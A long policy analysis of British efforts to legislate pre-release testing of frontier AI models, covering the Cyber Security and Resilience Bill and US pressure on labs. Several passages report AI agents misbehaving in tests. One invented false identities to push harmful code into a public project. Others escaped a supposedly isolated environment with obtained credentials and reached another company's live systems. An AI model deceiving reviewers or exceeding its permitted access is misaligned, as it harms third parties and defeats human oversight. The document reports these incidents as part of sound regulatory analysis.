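Anthropic may have had its own reason to withhold Mythos 5.1. In late July the Institute had run cyber tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, according to Ticong. In one run, an agent invented false identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations.

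A company that had just paused such tests might well have hesitated to hand over its next cyber model. The timing fits, since the pause came in August and the release on 1 September. But Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government and did not hint at a dispute over testing. Such hesitation also wouldn't clearly explain why the British government took the problem to Washington.

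American pressure fits more of the dates. Lutnick's order in June had shown Anthropic how much the administration could disrupt its business, and the company cited the US government when it launched Mythos 5.1. In September, a British official confirmed the White House request. The day after the Telegraph reported Washington's reversal, ministers announced that access would continue. This explanation is weaker because the date of the request is missing and no Anthropic model has been named as one the Institute has tested since.

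The two explanations overlap because every account describes a request rather than an order. The June export restrictions had ended, and no source mentions another legal ban on sharing Mythos 5.1 with the Institute. Anthropic could probably have refused, at some risk. The best-supported account is that it chose to do what the US government wanted.

When asked about legislation in August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. If Peter Kyle had introduced his bill by November 2025, as he had promised, Parliament might have passed it by the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

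Even then, much would have depended on the Act's wording. A duty to submit models before releasing them in Britain would not have applied, because Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain. Kyle's plan to make the existing agreements binding might have achieved little more, because Anthropic's published memorandum was vague. An Act would have covered Mythos 5.1 only if it applied to models that a company had finished but not yet offered to British users. Anthropic would then have faced both a British duty and an American request, and a British court might have struggled to enforce the duty against a US-based company.

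A duty to notify the government would have been easier for Anthropic to meet, because it could have told ministers about Mythos 5.1 without handing over the model that Washington wanted to protect. Ministers would then have had formal notice before the launch and could have raised the Institute's access with Anthropic and Washington while there was still time to test the model.

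## What does the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill add?

The Cyber Bill is the nearest thing to a frontier AI law that the government has put before Parliament. It began as a measure to protect hospitals, power networks and other essential services from cyberattacks. Ministers first proposed applying it to AI developers on 19 October 2026, when they tabled an amendment that would let the government inspect AI companies, including those based abroad, and test their systems. The amendment's stated purpose is to learn from incidents, and it does not appear to give the Institute a right to test a model before release.

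### The bill before the AI amendments

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, Britain's only cross-sector cyber security law. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, the regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Organisations in scope must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the computer systems their services depend on, and must tell their regulator about incidents that significantly disrupt those services.

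The bill would extend these rules to four more groups:

- Data centres above a certain size, with Ofcom as the day-to-day regulator.
- Medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. They would answer to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator.
- Large load controllers, which manage the electricity demand of smart appliances such as car chargers.
- Critical suppliers, which regulators would designate because essential or digital services rely on them. The government's example is a company that supplied pathology services to the NHS. A cyberattack on it in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

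AI developers are not on the list, but a critical supplier can be any kind of business, so a lab could become one if an essential service relied heavily enough on its model. An American lab would not be exempt, because the bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK without being established there, according to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith.

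Twelve regulators enforce the regime, each in its own sector, and the Institute is not one of them. The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, enforce it for electricity and gas in Great Britain.

The bill would require companies to report more incidents, and to do so faster. At present, a hospital does not have to tell its regulator about hackers who have entered its systems but not yet disrupted anything. It would have to report incidents that could have a significant impact, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive the reports at the same time as the regulator. The maximum fine for certain violations would be 10% of a company's global annual revenue, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Introduced into Parliament* (2025).

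Few of these duties would come into force at royal assent. The provisions on data centres, critical suppliers, incident reporting and ministerial directions cannot take effect without secondary legislation, and the government planned to consult on the details before making it. Any AI power in the bill that needs its own regulations will face a similar delay.

### "Last-resort" powers in the Commons

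The Labour MP Alex Sobel made an early attempt to use the bill for AI. In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), he proposed a new clause for what he called an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, and that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not the AI had acted autonomously.

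This power could be used only after something had gone wrong. A lab could have released a dangerous model in Britain without meeting the definition, as long as the model had not yet contributed to a compromise.

The Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June 2026. Members voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They rejected one that would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. Sobel's idea evidently did not make it into the bill, because peers were still asking for something similar in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported their call for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The other half of the problem in the headline was British companies' dependence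 on foreign technology, also the subject of the rejected amendment.

### Peers try to bring developers into scope

Members of the Lords tried to regulate AI companies directly. Baroness Kidron, who had led the fight over copyright, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service, alongside search engines. This would have given AI providers the same general duties as cloud companies. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes the version she had tabled by 14 August, which was meant to clarify whether the definition covered large language models and chatbots. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later added his name, and the explanatory note in a revised UK Parliament paper also mentioned AI agents.

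This was a probing amendment, which members table to make a minister explain what a bill means and usually withdraw after the debate. Even if the House had adopted it, the amendment would have required AI companies to secure their systems and report incidents, but not to submit models for testing.

Another of Lord Clement-Jones's proposals came much closer to a statutory Institute. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a supporting amendment about regulations made under a new clause called "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". The clause's title suggests a body with its own legal powers. Ministers would have set some of the detail later through the regulations.

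The government refused to extend the bill in these ways. Around the start of September, the minister said that existing safeguards, including the Institute's testing of models before release, made new powers unnecessary.

This argument had a serious weakness, because the safeguard was voluntary and peers wanted something that did not depend on the labs' consent. It was also badly timed, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute at about the same time. Testing before release also serves a different purpose from regulating incidents. Ofgem cannot learn from the Institute's tests, however good they are, why an agent failed months later in a particular company's control room.

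The minister had a better case against Kidron's amendment on its own. The 2018 regulations protect the computer systems behind a service, but much of the concern about frontier AI is over what a model can do even when those systems work perfectly. For example, a company could keep its servers very secure and still sell a model that helps people build weapons.

Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

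### Ministers' power over a lab's customers

The government had already proposed a power that could affect AI companies, although it does not mention them specifically. At the Lords committee stage, Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled government amendments on "vendor-related directions". They would let the Secretary of State tell an organisation that provides essential services to stop using another company's product.

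Ministers would first have to make regulations specifying which organisations could receive a direction. Both Houses would normally have to approve these regulations in advance. In an urgent case ministers could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The Secretary of State could then give a direction if a supplier's goods or services created, or could create, a risk to national security, and if the direction was necessary and proportionate.

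A direction could ban a product, require the organisation to remove or modify it, or demand information. The supplier could be based anywhere. The Secretary of State would have to consult the supplier and the organisation first where practicable, unless that would harm national security. The Secretary of State could also order both to keep the matter secret. Ministers would normally publish a notice of each direction, but could leave out anything that would harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage. They would report the totals to Parliament every year.

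This wording isn't limited to hardware or Chinese suppliers, so it could apply to an American AI model. A minister worried about a model could order the electricity companies and hospitals covered by the regulations to stop using it. That would give the government some bargaining power with the lab, which would not want to lose those customers.

But the duty to comply would fall on the customer. If the direction demanded information, the customer could provide only what it had, which would not include the lab's unpublished test results or a version of the model without safeguards. A lab that had received no direction itself could refuse to give the Institute any access without breaching these provisions.

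One amendment would also allow the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister usually based in the Cabinet Office, to exercise these powers. The Institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July, so its staff could easily advise on a direction about AI. Their advice would still depend on whatever access the lab had chosen to give them.

### The amendment of 19 October

The government changed its position in October. On the 12th, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control. He said they were looking at, for example, identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and understanding AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

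He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies that would have to carry them out. The government tabled its amendment a week later, which left little time for those discussions.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the official purpose is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. In the same package, the government proposed limiting international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Britain could therefore still tell the US government what it learned about an American lab's model.

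Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. The government could inspect them, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, and ministers could impose sanctions on a company that failed to comply. A lab would come into scope as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and build on without the developer's involvement, could also come into scope this way.

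These powers go well beyond anything in the bill as introduced. A requirement for a developer to test its own model resembles the duty Peter Kyle described in February 2024. The power to test a company's platform goes further, because officials would not have to rely on the company's account of the results.

The two accounts differ most on when officials could inspect a company. The official purpose suggests that they would investigate after an incident. Smith describes "very broad discretion", which suggests that they could inspect a company in scope whenever they thought it useful. A lab could then face questions about anything at any time, rather than rare investigations of particular failures. The consultation and secondary legislation could bring the powers closer to the official purpose, but a broadly drafted Act would let later ministers widen the rules again.

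### An example: an agent cuts off a town

Suppose a British electricity network company uses an AI agent to reroute power around faults. A contractor built the agent on an American lab's model. The agent misreads a sensor and disconnects a town.

1. Before the fault, the energy department and Ofgem can supervise how the network company manages risks to its systems, including the risks of using the agent. If the contractor is a managed service provider of at least medium size, the Information Commission can do the same with the contractor. Neither regulator has a claim on the lab unless someone has designated it a critical supplier.

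2. After the fault, the company has 24 hours to notify its regulator and 72 hours to send a fuller report, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. It probably has to report even though nobody hacked it, because the regulations take an "all-hazards" approach that includes equipment failure and human error. A near miss is less certain. If an engineer had stopped the agent in time, the incident might still have counted as one that could have had a significant impact. But the government presents the wider reporting rule as a response to "harmful cyber breaches", and an agent's mistake is not obviously a breach. Narayan was still listing near misses as a gap in October.

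3. The regulator then wants to know why the agent did it. It can ask the network company for records of the agent's commands, and perhaps the contractor for the instructions it gave the model. Neither company knows how the lab trained the model or what its own safety tests found. Under the bill as introduced, the regulator could only ask an undesignated lab for help. Under the October clause, once the lab was in scope, the government could inspect it, test the model or order the lab to run the tests, with sanctions if it refused.

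4. If ministers decide that the model threatens national security, they can direct the network company to stop using it, provided that regulations cover the company. They should normally consult the lab first. A ban would protect the network without requiring the lab to fix anything.

5. A month later the lab finishes a new model, which no British company uses yet. The network company has nothing to report about it, and a ban on the old model does not require the lab to let anyone examine the new one.

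The October clause makes the biggest difference at the third step, where investigators would otherwise depend on the lab's goodwill. Its effect at the fifth step is much less clear.

The Institute could provide expertise throughout. Narayan said in October that the government was working with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, among others, on a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. A regulator like Ofgem has little reason to employ people who can test a frontier model, so it would make sense to borrow them from the Institute, and they would then be working under the government's powers.

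### Too much power, or too little?

Smith's main complaint is that Parliament would have little chance to scrutinise the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it in either House. She also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk discouraging their developers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

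The complaint about scrutiny is largely fair. MPs had finished with the bill in June, before the clause existed. They would still have to agree to the clause when the bill returned from the Lords, but debates at that stage are short. No committee had taken evidence on it, and Parliament would be unable to amend the later regulations.

Some peers had made similar criticisms of the whole bill before AI was the issue. According to Parliament's explanatory notes, the Lords committee on delegated powers objected to letting ministers use regulations to change parts of the Act itself, including the rules on consulting about codes of practice. The Constitution Committee wanted companies to have a right of appeal against penalties for breaching a ministerial direction. Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendments to address both points, and another to require at least eight weeks of public consultation before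 ministers made certain regulations. These objections become more important if powers to inspect foreign AI companies rest on the same framework.

The argument about delayed releases is weaker. Britain had no frontier AI law when companies held back that 7%, so they must have had other reasons, such as data protection rules or a decision to launch elsewhere first. The higher figure for the EU suggests that extra regulation can slow releases, but it doesn't show that a power to investigate incidents in essential services would. Most labs would probably accept such an investigation more readily than a test they had to pass before launch.

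Other critics think the bill does too little. On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed, and urged ministers to extend it to more organisations. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, noted that the legislation had been in development for more than five years. The committee was mainly concerned with attacks by Russia, China and Iran, but a slow and incomplete cyber law would also be a poor way to regulate AI.

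The government reads the powers as being for incidents that affect essential services, which fits the rest of the bill. The critical supplier route also supports this reading, since a lab comes into scope because of who uses its products. But Smith is right that this limit may not restrict ministers much. Millions of people use the leading models, and it would be surprising if no British hospital, bank or power company depended on them, so every major lab may already meet the condition.

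### Could the Institute test a model before release?

The Bill probably gives the Institute no powers of its own. The powers Smith describes belong to the government, which had just rejected an attempt to give the Institute such powers. Ministers could ask the Institute's staff to carry out an inspection, but the Institute could not demand one.

The regime is also poorly suited to testing before release, because a lab becomes a critical supplier only once essential services rely on something it sells. A new company with a powerful first model and no customers would be outside the clause until after launch, however dangerous the model was. Labs would also have no duty to announce that they had finished training a model.

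The clause might help in one way. Designation applies to the supplier, so a lab whose current model runs in a British power network might remain in scope while it prepared the next one. If the secondary legislation let officials test any of the lab's models, they could try to examine an unreleased one. The lab would reply that Parliament had given officials the power to deal with risks to essential services, and that no essential service was using the new model. This would be a good argument, and ministers could not rely on defeating it.

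If the clause had been in force on 1 September, it probably would not have given the Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch, because no British essential service was using that model. At most, the government might have claimed access on the grounds that British companies used Anthropic's other models.

### The bill's progress

According to UK Parliament's page on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025 and carried it over into the new session in May 2026. It reached the Lords on 17 June, had its second reading there on 14 July, and went into committee on 1 September. The debate on the AI clause was due on 26 October, and Martin reported that a "major vote" on the bill would follow on 24 November.

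The bill had not yet become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass it. Even after royal assent, ministers would have to consult on the AI rules and put regulations before Parliament, so the labs are unlikely to face a binding demand under the new clause for some time.

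## What would a law on testing have to contain, and could it bind American companies?

A law on testing would have to define the models it covers, set when a lab must hand one over, and give someone the power to act on the results. Britain could enforce such a law against an American lab that sells there, because the lab would have British revenue to lose. It could do much less about a model a lab keeps out of Britain, or one the US government has barred the lab from sharing.

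Parliament would have little existing law to build on. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who found "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" in English law. The closest he could name were sector rules, such as those for medical devices and financial services, and broad emergency laws like the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Neither would give ministers a routine right to test a new general-purpose model.

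### The ten gaps MPs found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most direct case for a testing law in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

The committee drew on hearings in April and October. The October session opened with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explaining why they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement of its inquiry. The report also cites MI5 head Sir Ken McCallum on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons, and mentions AI agents that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. This is good evidence that the models can be dangerous and that Britain depends on the labs' goodwill, but weaker evidence that any particular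 law would help, since no country has much experience of compulsory testing.

The committee identified ten gaps. The examples beside them are illustrations.

| Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Nobody has decided how much help with a weapon is too much |
| No statutory power of access to models | A lab can refuse the Institute a model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Ministers may have only the lab's word that a safeguard works |
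| Too little control of internal use, training and containment | A lab can put an unreleased model to work on its own systems |
| No safety evidence required before release | A lab can launch first and publish its tests later |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | A lab can keep a near miss to itself |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers can only ask |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish weights that nobody can recall |
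| Inadequate liability and redress | A victim may not know which company to sue |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff who report a danger may lose their jobs |

The committee made recommendations on all ten, including legal access to models, independent verification and a power to stop. It did not think a testing law would be enough, and also proposed a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

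A testing law prescribes one step, and a lab that takes it has complied. The duty to prevent harm would instead let the company choose its precautions and hold it responsible if they were inadequate, much as British employers must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Such a duty depends on knowing who is responsible, which is not settled for AI agents. James Arnott, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Breese that an agent itself appears incapable of being liable for fraud, for example. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that only the developers and deployers can be responsible, because only they could have changed the outcome.

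### Which models, and from what point?

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes in its policy brief to regulate companies whose models exceed "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". A lab knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it starts, so a compute threshold would let it know in advance that the law will apply. A benchmark can detect abilities that come from better methods rather than more computation, but a model can't be scored until it exists. There is also no agreed benchmark for general intelligence, and a lab could try to keep its model's score down to avoid the rules.

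The Tony Blair Institute would have thresholds set outside the Act, along with the details of model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. This is sensible because a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. But the Act would need to state which dangers the threshold is meant to cover. Otherwise a later minister could raise the threshold until no lab met it.

Deciding when an updated model needs a new test is harder than setting thresholds. If the law required one test per training run, a test of Fable 5.1 might also clear Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. If it required a test after every change, labs would be submitting models constantly. A workable rule would probably require a new test when a model became substantially more capable, or when the lab removed a safeguard or gave many more people access to the model.

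Most proposals concentrate on release. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that this misses much of the danger. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. No customer was involved, so a duty that began at release would have made no difference. The committee's fourth gap, on internal use and containment, covers this kind of case. A law could address it by requiring a lab to notify the government before a large training run, and to show how it will contain the model before anyone uses it internally.

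Open-weight models need a separate rule, because weights cannot be recalled once they are published. The Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The Institute and its American counterpart published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying offensive operations. A law could require an interval between test results and the release of weights, but only for developers it could bind.

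### How much the testers would see

A duty to "give access" would achieve little on its own, because a lab could meet it by providing a two-day connection to an early version of its model. The Act or its regulations would have to set a minimum period of access and list what the lab must supply. Past tests suggest the list should include a version close to the final one, another with weakened safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and the lab's own test results.

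The EU's AI Act already provides some of these powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access through the lab's API or by other means, including the source code. But these are powers to investigate, and a lab does not need the Commission's approval before each launch. A reasonable starting point for a British minimum testing period would be 20 business days, which the EU's code treats as appropriate for most systemic risks. Small updates could have a shorter period.

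Deeper access increases the risk to the lab, because model weights are worth stealing and are harder to protect once they leave the lab. Testers can avoid most of this risk by working on the lab's computers or at its offices, so that the weights never move. Burnham's idea of embedding independent experts in the labs would allow very deep access in this way.

The law would still have to restrict how officials used and shared what they learned. It could criminalise disclosing a lab's secrets and bar the government from using test results for anything except safety and security. The limit on use would matter to a foreign company, because a report on how a model breaks into networks is also useful to an intelligence agency. Labs would also want a say over what was published. But if they could remove whatever they liked, the public would be no better informed than now, so a judge or regulator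 would have to settle disputes about redactions.

### Acting on the result

Tests rarely produce a clear pass or fail. The Institute can report that a model completed an attack in three of ten attempts, but someone must still judge whether that makes it too dangerous to sell. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This would keep the scientists out of politics, but a minister who wanted a lab's investment could approve its model without proper scrutiny. That is a reason to publish the thresholds for acceptable risk before the tests begin.

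Stopping a release would be the last resort in most cases. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* lists remedies ranging from better safeguards and limits on who may use a model to blocking some models from being built at all. A regulator might let a lab sell a model to vetted hospitals but not to the public, or delay the launch until the lab had fixed a specific weakness.

The law would also need a default for when the testers run out of time. Allowing release by default would let dangerous models through if the regulator were short-staffed, while blocking it by default would hold up harmless ones. Britain has a compromise in another field. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, companies must notify the government of certain takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI. Officials then have 30 working days to clear the deal or examine it further, and ministers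 can block it. A takeover that goes ahead without the required approval is legally void. The law could not void a model's release in the same way, but a fixed deadline with one possible extension would suit testing well.

The mildest penalty would be publicity, which Greg Clark's committee recommended in 2024. That might embarrass a lab that had refused testing on its own account, but it would do little to one that could say Washington had asked it to refuse. Fines would have to be large, because a lab racing a competitor might treat a small one as a cost of launching. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A British Act could also make senior managers personally liable for hiding a model or giving testers false information.

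A company facing these powers would need a quick route of appeal. In ordinary judicial review, a court decides whether an official acted lawfully but does not normally reassess the science. A specialist tribunal could do that, with closed hearings for evidence that would help an attacker. Parliament would also have to decide whether a ban stayed in force during the appeal. A ban on releasing open weights would have to, because the tribunal could not undo a release made while the appeal was pending.

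### Should the Institute have the powers?

The Tony Blair Institute wants the AI Security Institute to become an independent body at arm's length from ministers. It would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools and support outside assessments. The think tank argues that the AI Security Institute should not regulate, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

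The argument has some force. Labs have shown government testers model versions they never released and details of their internal security. A company's lawyers would be much more careful if those testers could fine it for what they found. The Institute might also lose technical staff. It appeals to researchers largely because they can work on new models and publish what they learn, and enforcement would bring case files, legal deadlines and more secrecy. The Commons committee agreed that the Institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and talent, and said Britain had to protect both. But nobody has shown that staff would leave, and some might prefer working for a body whose findings had consequences.

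Ritchie makes the opposing case that an adviser without powers cannot respond to a serious risk it finds. Trust helps least when a lab and the government disagree, or when someone else is putting pressure on the lab. Anthropic had cooperated closely with the Institute for two years before it withheld Mythos 5.1. A good relationship was therefore not enough, although American pressure could have complicated a legal duty too.

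ControlAI would resolve the dispute by making the AI Security Institute the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards. People who understand the tests would then make the decisions, but this would carry all the risks to trust and recruitment that the Tony Blair Institute describes.

Others would give the powers to a regulator separate from the Institute. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, the group proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harms. The Commons committee also favoured a separate regulator. The Institute would go on testing models and advising labs, while the regulator would issue the demands and take any criticism for them. Britain divides aviation oversight this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates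 the causes of crashes without apportioning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines.

Deciding what the Institute must tell the regulator is difficult. Labs would soon treat its staff as inspectors if it reported everything, but the regulator would have to make decisions without its findings if it reported nothing. Air accident law offers a partial model, because it protects sensitive records such as cockpit recordings while investigators publish their conclusions. An AI law could similarly protect the Institute's working papers, including records of candid conversations with a lab's engineers, while requiring it to report any finding above an agreed level of danger.

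A separate regulator would need its own technical staff, at least to question the Institute's advice, and such staff are scarce. Keeping the two bodies separate still looks like the better design. The Institute already briefs ministers when it finds something alarming, and labs share models with it knowing this. Sending the same warnings to a regulator would affect the response to them more than it would affect what labs have to reveal.

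Some proposals are much broader, though a narrow bill would serve the Institute's purposes better. Alex Sobel called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It would cover the whole supply chain, including the use of AI in decisions about individuals. Lord Holmes's private member's bill also covered the whole economy. The version he introduced in 2025 would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and accredit independent auditors, and would have required businesses that developed or used AI to submit to audits by them. It contained no threshold for frontier models and no duty to submit a model before release, so even if an auditor had found a flaw in a lab's procedures, the lab could still have launched its next model without showing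 it to the government.

### Making British sales conditional on testing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is true of what they do at home but less true of what they sell in Britain, where online platforms and cloud companies already have to follow British rules wherever they are based.

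A testing law that applied only to models trained in Britain would miss most models, which are trained abroad. Getty's dropped claim against Stability AI ran into the same problem. Chi Onwurah has suggested making sales in Britain conditional on testing instead, which would cover models wherever they were trained.

How far this would reach depends on what the lab does with the model.

| Situation | Reach of a British testing law |
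|---|---|
| The lab sells the model in Britain | Strong, because the lab has British revenue and often British staff |
| The lab has launched abroad and plans a British launch | Strong, but the lab may postpone the launch |
| The lab supplies only selected foreign customers, or uses the model internally | Weak, unless the duty covers all of the lab's models |
| Anyone can download the model | Weak, though the law could bind British companies that host it |
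| A US order bars the lab from sharing the model | Almost none without American consent |

Parliament could strengthen the third case by attaching the duty to the company. A lab that sold any frontier model in Britain would then have to submit all its new frontier models, including those it offered only to Americans. Under such a law, Anthropic could have sold Fable in Britain only if it had submitted Mythos to the Institute. This would close the biggest loophole in a sales-based law, but it would also use British market access to control what an American company did in the United States.

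The leading AI labs would find it much harder to ignore a British fine than some websites do, because they have more to lose in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan, which has no British operation to protect, had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have offices there and contracts with British businesses.

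A ban on sales would be a less credible threat than fines, because it would hurt British users as well as the lab. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to discover a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs 70% of all websites. A country that had blocked the newest models might be slower to find such flaws than the people attacking it. Britain also produces only about 3% of the world's economic output, so a lab could go without British sales for a while if it thought ministers would give in.

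### How often do labs hold back models?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has measured how often labs already delay British launches. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release with its American launch and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

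The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI counted 68 cases, so the total probably includes a model twice if it was late in both markets. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where a company had trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused a delay, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models were in effect for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce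 them until August 2026.

The averages combine companies with very different rates. Meta held back about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU, the highest rates of the four companies. No British delay involved the model that the research group Epoch AI ranked as most capable at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked first, though developers there could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. Delays became rarer over time, and no model on general release was delayed in the first five months of 2026.

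John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk of regulatory barriers causing delays". That is fair advice for anyone drafting a testing law, but the study cannot show how large the risk would be for such a law. A rule about personal data can stop a launch indefinitely, whereas a test with a deadline should not. The figures also count a minor image model and a flagship equally, so they do not measure what users lost.

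Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because European regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If they are right, how much a testing law delayed labs would depend heavily on how clear it was. Labs could plan around a fixed list of requirements and a known deadline more easily than around a regulator that could ask for anything at any time.

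A British testing duty need not delay a model's release if the Institute tested the model during the 30 days when American officials can already have it. If the Institute had to wait until the Americans had finished, the lab might release the model in the United States first and in Britain later.

GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. It cited the export controls on Anthropic and the models that labs had released only to selected organisations in 2026.

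### When Washington objects

As Woodward and Rogoyski describe them, the June 2026 export controls required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. When Anthropic withdrew the models, businesses and governments in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

The Institute's testers are mostly foreign persons under such an order. If a British Act had required Anthropic to submit the models that month, the company could have complied only by getting a licence or breaking American law. A lab with its headquarters, executives and computers in the United States would almost certainly put American law first.

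Parliament could excuse a lab that a foreign government had legally barred from complying, but the US government could then suspend the British duty whenever it liked by issuing an order. Without that exception, companies would be fined for failing to do something they could not lawfully do, which would be unfair and would probably not get the model handed over. English courts face a similar problem in civil cases. They can order a party to disclose documents even if that breaks foreign law, but they weigh how likely prosecution is.

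A British Act could excuse a company from testing if a legal ban prevented it, but not if the company had only received an informal request, like the one the White House made in September 2026. This might help labs that wanted to keep working with the Institute, because they could tell American officials that they were legally obliged to. The officials would then have to issue a formal order against an ally or let the test go ahead.

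Britain would still have to consider the risk of American retaliation. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The federal government has also actively opposed attempts by US states to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS.

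Britain has backed down once before in a comparable dispute. In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers, and American officials took up the case. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. According to later press reports, the Home Office issued a second order limited to British users.

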